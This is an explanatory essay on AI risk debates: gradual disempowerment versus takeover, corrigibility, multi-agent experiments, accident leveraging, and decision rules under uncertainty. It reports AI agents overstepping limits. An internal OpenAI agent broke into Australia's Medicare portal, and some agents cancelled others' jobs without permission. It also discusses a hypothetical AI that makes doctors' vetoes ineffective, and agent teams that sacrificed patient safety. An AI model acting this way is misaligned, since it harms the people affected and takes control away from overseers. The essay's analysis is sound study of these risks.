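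David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that Davidson examines the economy, culture and the state separately, when changes in one can drive changes in the others. He worries more about the spread of the idea that people should hand power to AI as fast as possible than about people failing to get a basic income.

Krueger also thinks powerful people might knowingly give up control. A ruler might accept a bargain that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then leaves his AI free to do anything. Once some people accept such bargains, others may have to do the same to keep up. Even when people would all gain by cooperating, they may fail to agree on how to divide the benefits.

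Truthful advice may not prevent this. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can gain $1 million by replacing its human decision-makers, but doing so causes $2 million of damage, shared equally by all 1,000. A company that goes ahead bears only $2,000 of the damage it causes, so an AI serving that company's interests will recommend going ahead. If they all follow this advice, each gains $1 million and loses $2 million.

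With only two companies, each would bear $1 million of the damage it caused and would gain nothing by going ahead. Davidson imagines a few dozen leaders who can reach an agreement, while Krueger and his co-authors imagine competition at many levels. The AI advisers could recommend an agreement among all 1,000 companies, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

### What does it cost to keep people in charge?

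Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that gradual disempowerment would occur if each AI could be aligned with its developer or user at little extra cost. He expects owners and officials to ask AI what would happen under a proposed way of running their institution, and to reject the proposal if they would lose power. Shareholders, for example, could vote against such a proposal without needing an international treaty. Greenblatt does worry that some people will use AI to seize power from others, but he thinks that danger calls for substantially different precautions from the ones Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

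Kulveit asks who would seek this advice and what the AI would be free to say. A citizen's AI assistant might explain that avoiding disempowerment requires massive government reform, then refuse to help because destabilising the government is illegal.

People also ignore good advice. Another participant in the debate proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", according to which an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and they would have warned against them. Either he didn't ask or the warning made no difference. An AI that insisted on giving unwelcome advice would be closer to user alignment, but customers might switch to an AI that didn't.

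Good advice can also make people dependent. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models someone who follows an AI adviser's messages and measures disempowerment as

Dis = V(alone) − E[V(with adviser)]

V(alone) is the value the person could originally have achieved without the adviser, and E[V(with adviser)] is the expected value when they respond to its advice. Both measure value by the person's original goals. Under the model's assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, the person can secure less value without relying on its messages, even if their goals never change.

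Suppose a woman could originally achieve 60 alone and now achieves 80 with an adviser. She is better off by this measure, but if she could now achieve only 30 alone, she depends on the adviser remaining good.

Much of Greenblatt's disagreement with his critics is about whether keeping people in charge is a one-time burden or a permanent one. One critic imagines two competing companies. The first asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible, and the second also insists that people stay in charge. The critic expects the first to win. Greenblatt answers that if alignment is solved, the second company's AI can compete just as hard and leave people to decide how to use what it gains, with almost no disadvantage to the company.

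If alignment isn't solved, he supposes that the second company pauses for a month to work on it, with a 50% chance of success. Its lead over its rival is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead. Since it needs a lead of more than a month to win after the pause, its chance of winning with aligned AI falls from 1/2 to

2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

Greenblatt counts this as a failure of alignment, not gradual disempowerment. His critic expects the costs to continue, partly because people would have to keep checking that each new AI is aligned, and companies willing to skip the checks would get ahead.

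The difference matters a great deal over time. If two companies start at the same size and keeping people in charge costs one of them 5% of its size once, it ends up with 48.7% of their combined resources. If it falls behind by 5% every year, its share after t years is

0.95ᵗ / (1 + 0.95ᵗ)

That is about 7% after 50 years. A one-time cost is a reason to fund alignment research until it succeeds, but a recurring cost is also a reason to fund agreements and regulators, since even good alignment methods won't stop careless companies from outgrowing careful ones.

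David Duvenaud, another of Kulveit's co-authors, concedes that alignment with designers' intentions might be enough. He thinks the answer depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. For example, AI diplomats might end an arms race between towns or invent new ways to threaten one another. He compares people's possible future to that of monkeys whose forest lies next to a human city. Some humans represent the monkeys faithfully, but companies and governments keep bidding for the land or taxing it, until even monkeys with investments have to sell. Duvenaud suggests that the misalignment of our civilisation may be a second alignment problem.

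### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Two studies from late 2026 tested a small part of Duvenaud's question by comparing groups of AI agents with single ones.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues gave the same jobs to one agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models in turn. One job was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, because they could not meet both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

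Teams sacrificed more safety than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the two least capable.

On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. Capability therefore didn't predict how much safety a team would lose.

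Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would miss sick patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. They explained the gap on the news task less well.

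Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document from the manager with a designated safety lead who could change any part of the program. These results are relevant to developer alignment because every programmer can follow instructions while nobody checks the result. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task can be sensible obedience.

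*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that acted for everyone with a team of agents that each acted for a different person, across 77 scenarios in four settings. The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message one another.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5: separate agents | Opus 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent |
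|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget (share of the best possible result) | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merging software changes before a deadline (share of the best possible result) | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Booking urgent patients into a full clinic, with facts spread over several calls (patients handled successfully) | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as the teams did. Team members usually sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often acted before the message arrived. In the computing setting, many agents in large teams never did anything. Some models also cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission, though Opus 5 never did.

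Simple changes often helped. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 95% of cases when the clinic's agents received clearer instructions, including never to send an urgent patient elsewhere. The single agent without those instructions succeeded in 84%. Computing teams of four or eight with an added leader, told to put the most valuable jobs first, also did better than one agent acting for everyone.

Similar models can fail together even without a dispute. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents that received a shared warning kept avoiding the emptier of two roads. More than half of the 240 human participants averaged under 60 minutes per journey, but no agent did. The study attributes this to similar models reacting the same way to the same information. People had more varied habits, which may have spread them across both roads.

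These experiments count against assuming that good individual systems add up to good collective outcomes. Großmann draws this conclusion from earlier research and uses it to argue that alignment has to be established again at each level of organisation. But he acknowledges that none of those studies showed the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. *Aligning AI Teams* and *Worse Together* don't show this either, so Davidson can reply that better alignment would remove the failures.

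They also provide little direct evidence about gradual disempowerment. Nobody in them lost a job, a vote or the ability to refuse an AI's decision, and some of the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as acting before reading a message.

The remedies also don't transfer easily to society. A company can appoint a safety lead for its agents, but no one has authority over all rival companies and countries. Creating such an authority, or letting a single AI act for everyone, might improve coordination by concentrating power. Anyone who shares Davidson's worry about that concentration has reason to hesitate before copying the arrangement that worked best in the laboratory.

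### AI that accepts correction

In the debate over *Gradual Disempowerment*, one alignment researcher claimed that a corrigible AI, meaning one that people can correct, would solve the problem directly. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* explains that such an AI would reliably cooperate with its programmers even as it became more powerful and even if its goals were still imperfect. The researcher compared it to a prosthetic leg, which extends what its owner can do, and compared an independent AI to a sedan chair, in which other people carry the passenger.

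An AI can have good intentions without being corrigible. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even without competition, a single AI with a correctly specified goal of promoting human welfare could have reason to make people's authority ineffective. For example, a hospital's AI might find that doctors' vetoes delay treatment. If patients lose almost nothing when the vetoes stop working, a goal that counts only patients' welfare gives the AI little reason to preserve the vetoes, but a corrigible AI would still keep them working.

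Nobody yet knows how to build such a system reliably, and the researcher who proposed it as the solution admits that it is still mostly a concept. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* warns that corrigibility becomes harder to train as AI gets smarter. Max Harms, interviewed by Robert Wiblin, suggests making corrigibility an AI's only goal, since any other goal could give it a reason to resist correction. Harms calls this plan "extremely dangerous" and would prefer to slow down AI development. At the time of the interview, effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time.

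Even perfect corrigibility would mainly protect the people who control the AI. A bank's directors could switch off the AI that replaced its loan officers, but the loan officers couldn't. Giving everyone a corrigible assistant would help more, provided people had roughly equal wealth and computing power. Duvenaud's reply still applies, because even fully aligned personal assistants may be unable to stop their users from competing in ways that harm them all.

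### Handing over decisions

The two sides disagree most sharply about what to do with an AI that works well. Kulveit and colleagues would keep people involved in critical decisions even if AI were reliable, because people lose influence when institutions no longer need them. Davidson thinks that aligned AI could increase people's effective control, and that refusing to hand over decisions to it could be "a grave mistake". He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that once far more capable AI exists, leaving big decisions to people might be like leaving them to a ten-year-old.

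This conflict would remain even with unlimited money. A law requiring a human to approve every major medical decision protects people's influence on one view and costs lives on the other. Davidson does want strong evidence of deep alignment first, so part of the disagreement is about how strong the evidence must be. If handing over decisions brings a gain G when the AI is aligned and a loss L when it isn't, it is worth doing when the probability of alignment, p, satisfies

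p > L / (G + L)

If the gain is 10 and the loss is 90, people would need to be more than 90% confident to justify handing over decisions. If they could take the decisions back quickly enough to limit the loss to 10, a little over 50% would be enough. Handoff is therefore much easier to justify while people can still reverse it. But a hospital that dismissed its doctors five years ago can't take its decisions back in a week.

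The probability p also has to refer to the right kind of alignment. A health ministry might be 99% sure that its AI will follow the ministry's instructions but only 60% sure that those instructions serve patients. Testing can raise the first figure, but raising the second requires ways for patients to challenge the ministry and for voters to replace its leaders.

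## Should society act in advance or respond as harms appear?

Two governments can plan the same safeguard but disagree about when to introduce it. Suppose both want to require hospitals to keep enough doctors to run their wards without AI. One passes the law this year, because a hospital can't quickly replace doctors it has dismissed. The other waits to see whether hospitals come to depend on AI, because the law is expensive and may address the wrong problem.

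Waiting is reasonable if a warning will come before the harm becomes irreversible and people will still be able to act on it. A misaligned AI that hides its intentions until it can win gives no such warning, so someone who fears a takeover wants safeguards early. Gradual harm would leave more time to respond, but it may weaken the courts, elections and public agencies needed to do so.

### The case for waiting

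In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that most work on gradual disempowerment should wait. It may be too late to stop an AI takeover, or a coup by people using AI, once it becomes apparent. Powerful systems or people would also be pushing to bring it about, so resistance might fail. Work on those dangers is therefore urgent.

A gradual loss of influence would give researchers time to study it as it happened. They could see which institutions were failing and design better responses than anyone can today. More capable AI could help them, as long as it wasn't severely misaligned. If everyone were losing power, they would also all have a strong reason to stop it.

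This argument is about priorities, and it doesn't assume that gradual harms are minor. A team that spends this year designing taxes for an economy without wages may find ten years later that the economy is nothing like the one it planned for. The team could have spent the year on preventing takeover, where delay does more harm.

The argument depends on what else changes during the wait. Roughly,

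chance that a response succeeds = chance that people know what to do × chance that they can still do it

Suppose people today have a 40% chance of choosing the right response and a 90% chance of being able to carry it out, so they succeed 36% of the time. Ten years of research and experience raise the chance of choosing correctly to 80%. If institutions weaken over that time and the chance of carrying out the response falls to 60%, the chance of success is 48%, and waiting was the better choice. If the chance of carrying it out falls to 40%, the chance of success is 32%, and acting earlier would have been better. With these invented figures, waiting is better as long as the chance of carrying out the response stays above 45%.

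### When the harm weakens the response

Kasirzadeh gives a reason to expect a large fall. She argues that society becomes less able to correct itself as disruptions build up, so each new disruption is more likely to make existing problems worse. She draws the decline as a zigzag, in which local recoveries interrupt a general slide towards fragility. A government could easily mistake a recovery for proof that it can cope. For example, if a country restores power within a day of a cyberattack, ministers may conclude that the grid is resilient, even if the repair depended on a few engineers who are about to retire.

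Gradual disempowerment could have a similar effect, since strikes and elections would lose their force. Davidson explores how a late response might fail in a scenario he wrote to challenge his own view, in which AI doesn't seek power but is still somewhat misaligned. Hundreds of executives, officials and company owners would have to agree to change course. They don't expect to die, so they have only a weak selfish reason to act, and many have adopted ideologies that deny anything valuable is being lost. They treat warnings as attacks on their status.

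Even if leaders wanted an agreement, countries wouldn't reveal their methods to a rival's inspectors, a problem Carlsmith sees with international safety checks. Using an AI as the inspector wouldn't solve this, because neither country could trust the other's AI without inspecting it first. Davidson finds the scenario coherent but thinks changes this large are unlikely.

Whether to act in advance or wait probably depends on the policy. A government can start sending people money fairly quickly, and it will know more about how much they need once jobs have begun to disappear. Training a generation of doctors or rebuilding the independence of the courts takes much longer. Measurement also has to start early. To know in 2036 how far human influence has declined, using metrics like those Kulveit and colleagues propose, statisticians will need figures from before the decline.

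### Survival stories and useful accidents

Some philosophers hope that an accident will serve as a warning. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe four "survival stories", or ways humanity could survive the development of AI, each of which calls for different work.

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientists never find a way to build extremely powerful AI | Little about takeover, which leaves time for lesser harms such as misinformation |
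| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would lead to it | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity | Improve alignment and try to cooperate with AI |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Prevent accidents and monitor AI closely |

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the risk is the product of each story's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of coming true, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The risk is 0.01% if each chance is 90%, and about 66% if each is 10%.

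Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "survival" to mean more than avoiding extinction. They also count it as a failure if people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. But they don't count it as a failure if AI has political control and leaves people largely free in their personal lives, so some comfortable versions of gradual disempowerment would count as survival.

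A ban is hard to achieve because people disagree about whether AI is dangerous, companies and governments want its benefits, and nobody wants to stop while rivals continue. An accident could persuade doubters and give countries an obvious point on which to agree, such as a ban on the capability that caused it. Cappelen and colleagues think that to have this effect, the accident would have to be fairly large, clearly caused by an AI system, and hard to dismiss as a flaw that developers could easily fix. Larger accidents would be more persuasive, but they are also less likely to happen.

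Accidents sometimes slow or stop the use of a technology, but not always. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made it harder to build nuclear reactors. Yet societies have not banned cars, even though road accidents kill more than a million people a year.

This reasoning weakens the case for preventing accidents. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should leave cities unprotected, since stopping one accident prevents its harm and may barely change the chance of a ban. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use an accident to build support for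 a ban.

But they also suggest that people who take this approach may have reason to prefer liability to licensing. Licensing requires a company to show that a system is safe before releasing it, while liability lets the company release the system and pay for any damage. Someone who fears that the first serious accident will be a successful takeover would want licensing, so even people who agree that AI could destroy humanity can disagree about whether to regulate before or after an accident.

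Vredenburgh (2025) raises a moral objection in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a reply to the journal version of the paper. A regulator who leaves safety rules weak because they believe only an accident will produce a ban intends the harm as a means to a good result, and so seems to use the victims merely as a means. A regulator who kept the rules weak only to promote economic growth might avoid this objection, but humanity would then have to rely on luck for an accident severe enough to cause a ban but not to end civilisation.

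Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they do not support causing or allowing accidents, in the ordinary moral sense of "allowing". They want people to work hard for a ban once an accident has happened. This answers the objection to preparation, because legislators can draft an emergency ban in advance while doing everything they can to avoid needing it. It is a less convincing defence of weaker rules before release.

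### When no accident comes

Vredenburgh also objects that an accident may not help society guard against accumulative risk, which she calls "aggregative". Some connected systems withstand every shock until they have become weak enough to reach a tipping point, so nothing alarming happens before then.

Her example is the 2008 financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from others, so its trouble didn't lead to stricter rules. The banking system looked strong because it kept surviving, but each reduction in reserves left it less able to survive the next shock.

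A simplified version shows why a record of survival can mislead. Suppose there are ten banks, and any bank in trouble can borrow all the cash the others hold. Each year one bank suddenly has to pay out 20 units. A regulator can just watch what happens, or also check whether the banks could have paid out 40.

| Cash in each bank | Total cash | Actual shock of 20 | Test with a shock of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
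| 10 | 100 | Banks survive | Pass |
| 5 | 50 | Banks survive | Pass |
| 3 | 30 | Banks survive | Fail |
| 1.5 | 15 | Banks fail | Fail |

A regulator who only watches for failures sees no difference between banks with ten units of cash and banks with three. Testing the banks against an imagined shock reveals the weakness while they still have time to rebuild their reserves. Central banks have relied much more on these stress tests since the crisis. They estimate how a sudden change in the economy would affect a bank and whether it would still meet its requirements for capital and ready cash.

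Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar ways to measure how vulnerable society is to AI. The sector monitors that Kasirzadeh proposes would record harms that have already occurred, and stress tests would add estimates of what a larger shock would do. For example, officials could examine whether hospitals, payment systems and emergency services would keep working if one major AI provider failed for a week.

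Stress tests are limited because testers must choose the shock in advance. Banking regulators can at least express the shock in money, but nobody has an equally clear measure of whether citizens could remove a government that no longer needed their work. A country might pass every test of its power grid while its people were losing control of the state.

If AI plateaued and never became capable enough to seize power, the danger of takeover would be gone, but companies and governments could keep spreading existing systems through the economy, the military and public services. Vredenburgh argues that such a plateau wouldn't rule out a collapse. Someone who fears only takeover could relax after a plateau, while someone who accepts Kasirzadeh's argument about accumulative risk would still want limits on how institutions use the AI they have.

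Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model covers this case because it looks thousands of years ahead. If fairly weak AI caused human extinction over hundreds of years, it would have been powerful enough to destroy humanity, so there would have been no technical plateau in their sense. This keeps the four stories consistent, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do. If AI progress stopped in 2030, a minister couldn't tell whether humanity had reached a safe plateau or begun a slower decline.

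Vredenburgh would also widen the definition of existential risk to include a future in which people survive but AI takes so many resources that their lives become unacceptably poor. Cappelen and colleagues accept that they left this out but doubt it is likely. They ask why AI would stop at reducing people to bare subsistence, rather than drive them to extinction, if it were competing with them for resources.

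Mass unemployment might be the missing warning. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, two other critics of the paper, suggest that unrest over rapid automation is the most feasible route to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, though New Jersey still bans self-service petrol. Unrest in Europe would also have little effect on American or Chinese policy. And AI becomes harder to remove as more companies use it, so by the time job losses create support for a ban, it may be harder to carry out.

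### Small decisions and the precautionary principle

If governments can't count on an accident to prompt action, they might act on the risk itself. Roughly, the precautionary principle is that decision-makers should not choose a policy that is likely enough to cause very serious harm. It seems well suited to existential risk, because it can justify giving up large benefits to avoid a small chance of disaster.

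Vredenburgh, drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, points out that the answer depends on how many decisions one considers at once. Suppose a government refuses any policy with more than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Officials then consider 100 uses of AI, such as automating a benefits office or a power station, and each adds an independent risk of 0.1%. Every use is ten times safer than the limit, so they approve all of them. The total risk is

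1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

That is more than nine times the limit. The total passes 1% with the eleventh approval, although the eleventh use adds the same 0.1% as the others. In practice nobody would know exactly where the limit lay, so officials could always reason that one more approval would make no difference.

Accumulative risk is probably worse than this, because the uses of AI aren't independent. If each use makes the next a little more dangerous, so that the added risk rises steadily from 0.1% for the first to 0.3% for the hundredth, the total risk is about 18%, even though every decision still passes the 1% test.

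A takeover can come about in the same way, since each slightly more capable model may add only a little risk. Vredenburgh therefore treats this as a problem for both takeover and slow harms, though it is more obvious with slow harms. A single model might cause a takeover by itself, but accumulative harm may be severe only when many systems act together, so someone who examines one system at a time could miss it completely.

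The principle doesn't settle how many decisions to consider together. Each use of AI has large benefits and very small risks when considered alone, so caution may even seem to favour approving it, but considering all the uses together calls for restraint. Vredenburgh expects politics and culture to determine which view prevails. She is pessimistic about governments taking the longer view, given the short-sighted response to climate change.

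Cappelen and colleagues sympathise with this as a description of politics, but they think that someone who applied the principle ideally would still impose a ban at some point. Each year of AI development makes further development more likely, because society comes to depend on the technology, and a careful decision-maker would count that effect. In the example, if approving one use guaranteed that ten more would follow, officials should judge all eleven together. Their combined risk is about 1.1%, so the first approval would already break the rule. The total eventually crosses the limit, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

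A government could apply this reasoning by setting a limit on total risk and subtracting the risk of each new use from it. With a limit of 1%, it could approve ten uses in the example and would then have to make existing ones safer before allowing an eleventh. Proposals to pace AI development with a shared ceiling on capability work somewhat like this. But enforcing a limit on total risk would require one body with authority over hospitals, banks, armies and AI companies, and nobody can measure the risk from a single use to a tenth of a percentage point. As Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge, a ban in Europe alone would have little effect on the total if the United States and China carried on.

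### The Medicare breach

Events in 2026 partly tested the hope that accidents would be useful. In June, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it turned to the Medicare portal and obtained both public and non-public data there. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

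| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
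| 10 November | The government announces new safeguards | 144 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It sent its warning to an inbox for public tips, where nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Anthony Albanese complained about the delay. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese also described the breach in a speech to the United Nations, and adds that three other government systems may have been compromised.

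These delays support Davidson's view that fast-moving dangers need advance preparation. The agent was researching medical spending and did little damage, but an AI trying to escape human control could do a great deal in 83 days. A rule requiring companies to report a breach within a day of discovering it would have cut the delay by about four weeks. But OpenAI may have taken nearly eight weeks to discover the breach, and shortening that time would require better monitoring of agents while they work.

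The Australian government responded fairly quickly once it knew. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies developing the most advanced AI will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and use, and rapidly report incidents to the government. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach, including one to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents.

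Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes another proposal, which would create a "failure to prevent" offence. A company could face criminal charges if a model it developed did something harmful and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The offence would hold companies accountable after the event, while independent evaluation is meant to catch problems earlier, so the government chose some of each approach.

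Australia might have adopted similar rules without the breach, though somewhat later. Pearlman's *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) presents the breach as strengthening a campaign that Albanese had already begun. Other events had also increased public concern. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) mentions a string of hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

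The accident didn't produce a ban on developing more powerful AI, which is what a cultural plateau would require. Cappelen and colleagues' conditions help explain why. An AI system clearly caused the breach, but Albanese called its direct effects minor. And because the agent lacked the usual safeguards, people could reasonably see the problem as one that OpenAI could fix. The episode suggests that a small accident can lead to stricter supervision, but it provides little evidence about what governments would do after a large one.

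The new safeguards mainly address dangerous behaviour by advanced models, so they are more useful against takeover than against a slow loss of human influence. The breach had a date, a victim and a company to blame, which makes it possible to write a rule for reporting such events. But a country that gradually stops needing its citizens' work may never have an incident to report. The new regulator could still build expertise that helps with both dangers if it can hire the right people. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the government's plan.

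Australia also had a warning that year that didn't come from an attack. In October, security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and the government took several of its websites offline for urgent repairs. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, later said that Australia should use the technology to find weaknesses before others do. The equivalent for accumulative risk would be to look for public services that staff could no longer provide without AI.

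## What should be done by someone unsure which framing is right?

People who accept both arguments may still not know whether takeover or broad disruption is the greater danger, and they rarely have time to find out before acting. Governments are already deciding who may build advanced AI and how much hospitals and ministries may depend on it. Decision theory offers several rules for choosing under this uncertainty, but they don't always lead to the same policy.

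### Expected value, regret and "good enough"

Suppose a government can choose among three policies. Under Restrict, it limits powerful AI to a few closely watched developers. Under Resilience, it makes powerful AI widely available and spends heavily on society's defences. Under Mixed, it does some of each. The figures below are illustrative, and each percentage is the total chance of an existential catastrophe.

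| Policy | If takeover is the main danger | If disruption is the main danger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 4% | 14% | 9 points |
| Resilience | 12% | 5% | 8 points |
| Mixed | 7% | 7% | 3 points |

If q is the probability that takeover is the main danger, the expected chance of catastrophe, in per cent, is

Restrict: 4q + 14(1 − q) = 14 − 10q

Resilience: 12q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 7q

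Mixed: 7

Restrict has the highest expected value only if q is above 70%, and Resilience only if q is below about 29%. Mixed is best between those figures, even though it would not be the best response to either danger if officials knew which one they faced. Officials therefore don't need a precise estimate of q. An official who puts it at 40% should choose the same policy as one who puts it at 60%.

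Regret is the gap between a policy's result and the best available result, given which danger turns out to be greater. If the government chooses Restrict and disruption is the main danger, it faces a 14% risk instead of the 5% under Resilience, so its regret is 9 percentage points. Someone using the minimax regret rule chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is Mixed.

Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret requires no probabilities, which is attractive when nobody can agree on them, but it also ignores good evidence. When q is 95%, Restrict has an expected risk of 4.5% and Mixed has 7%, yet Mixed is still the choice under this rule.

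An option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose Mixed isn't available. The government would choose Resilience, whose largest regret is 8 points, over Restrict, whose largest regret is 9. Someone then proposes a total ban on AI, which would leave a risk of 1% if takeover is the main danger and 20% if disruption is. This raises the largest regret for Resilience to 11 points, in the takeover case, but leaves the largest for Restrict at 9. The government should therefore switch to Restrict, even though the ban has a largest regret of 15 points and no chance of adoption.

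Another approach is to decide what outcome would be good enough, then look for the policy that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call this "robust satisficing". If a risk of up to 8% is acceptable, only Mixed is good enough whichever danger is greater. But if the limit is 6%, Mixed fails in both cases, while Restrict and Resilience each pass in one.

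*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses two challenges to robust satisficing. The first is that it may depend on hidden probabilities. With the 6% limit, for example, someone might choose between Restrict and Resilience by asking which succeeds in more possible futures, which is close to asking which danger is more probable. The second is that it's unclear why anyone should settle for good enough instead of seeking the best option and counting robustness as one of its merits. Mixed may meet an 8% limit, but that is no reason to ignore a policy that would lower the risk to 5% in both cases.

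### Choosing without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor reject expected-value calculations for AI risk. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a sound probability estimate requires either a record of similar events, as with car accidents, or a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, and forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are also uncertain, since a restriction meant to reduce catastrophic risk might increase it.

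Avoiding q doesn't answer this objection, because the government still has to estimate the six risks in the table. If Mixed's risk were 9% in both cases instead of 7%, it would not have the best expected value, whatever q is.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions are wrong. Whether a policy passes that test depends on what would happen without it. If doing nothing carries a 13% risk in either case, Resilience and Mixed pass, but Restrict fails because it leaves a 14% risk when disruption is the main danger. If doing nothing carries a 10% risk, Resilience fails too.

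They also object on political grounds, arguing that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop a model therefore needs a stronger justification than paying for better defences, and they see no clear way to include that difference in a cost-benefit calculation. Someone who fears a takeover could reply that a company building a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who reasonably object to it.

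Some policies avoid most of this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor call a policy "no regret" if it helps however AI develops. Their examples include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, building early-warning systems and requiring reports of harmful incidents. A government could begin with these while it debates access. The name is slightly misleading, since money spent on these policies could still have done more good elsewhere.

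### When mixing fails

The figures for Mixed assume that carrying out half of each policy still brings much of its benefit, but some measures achieve very little until they are nearly complete. If inspectors visit only half of the large data centres, a company can train a forbidden model in the other half. A hospital that keeps only half the doctors it would need to operate without AI may still have to close when its systems fail.

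The parts of a compromise can also undermine each other. A government might restrict the best models to five companies while funding the release of open models that are nearly as capable. Attackers could then get most of what they wanted from the open models, and the five companies would still dominate the market for the best systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise is "unlikely to work" because measures that contain a superintelligence can worsen the dangers of ordinary AI, and vice versa.

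Suppose these problems raise the risk under Mixed to 11% if takeover is the main danger and 10% if disruption is. Tossing a coin between Restrict and Resilience would be safer than Mixed in both cases, with risks of 8% and 9.5%. But Mixed would still have the smallest maximum regret of the three original policies, at 7 points. Someone who compared only those three and minimized maximum regret would therefore choose Mixed, even though it is not the best policy at any value of q.

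A government can often avoid the problem by combining complete measures that don't interfere with each other. For example, it could inspect every data centre able to train the largest models and also pay for backup systems in every hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise is also healthy in research funding, since a grant to study deceptive AI doesn't spoil a study of how criminals use chatbots.

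### Layers of defence

Effort can also be divided according to the stage at which it would stop a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, and response keeps it from reaching a global scale. Resilience, which has a narrower meaning here than in the debate over access to AI, keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. The chance that a particular risk causes extinction is

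p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe despite prevention, g is the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

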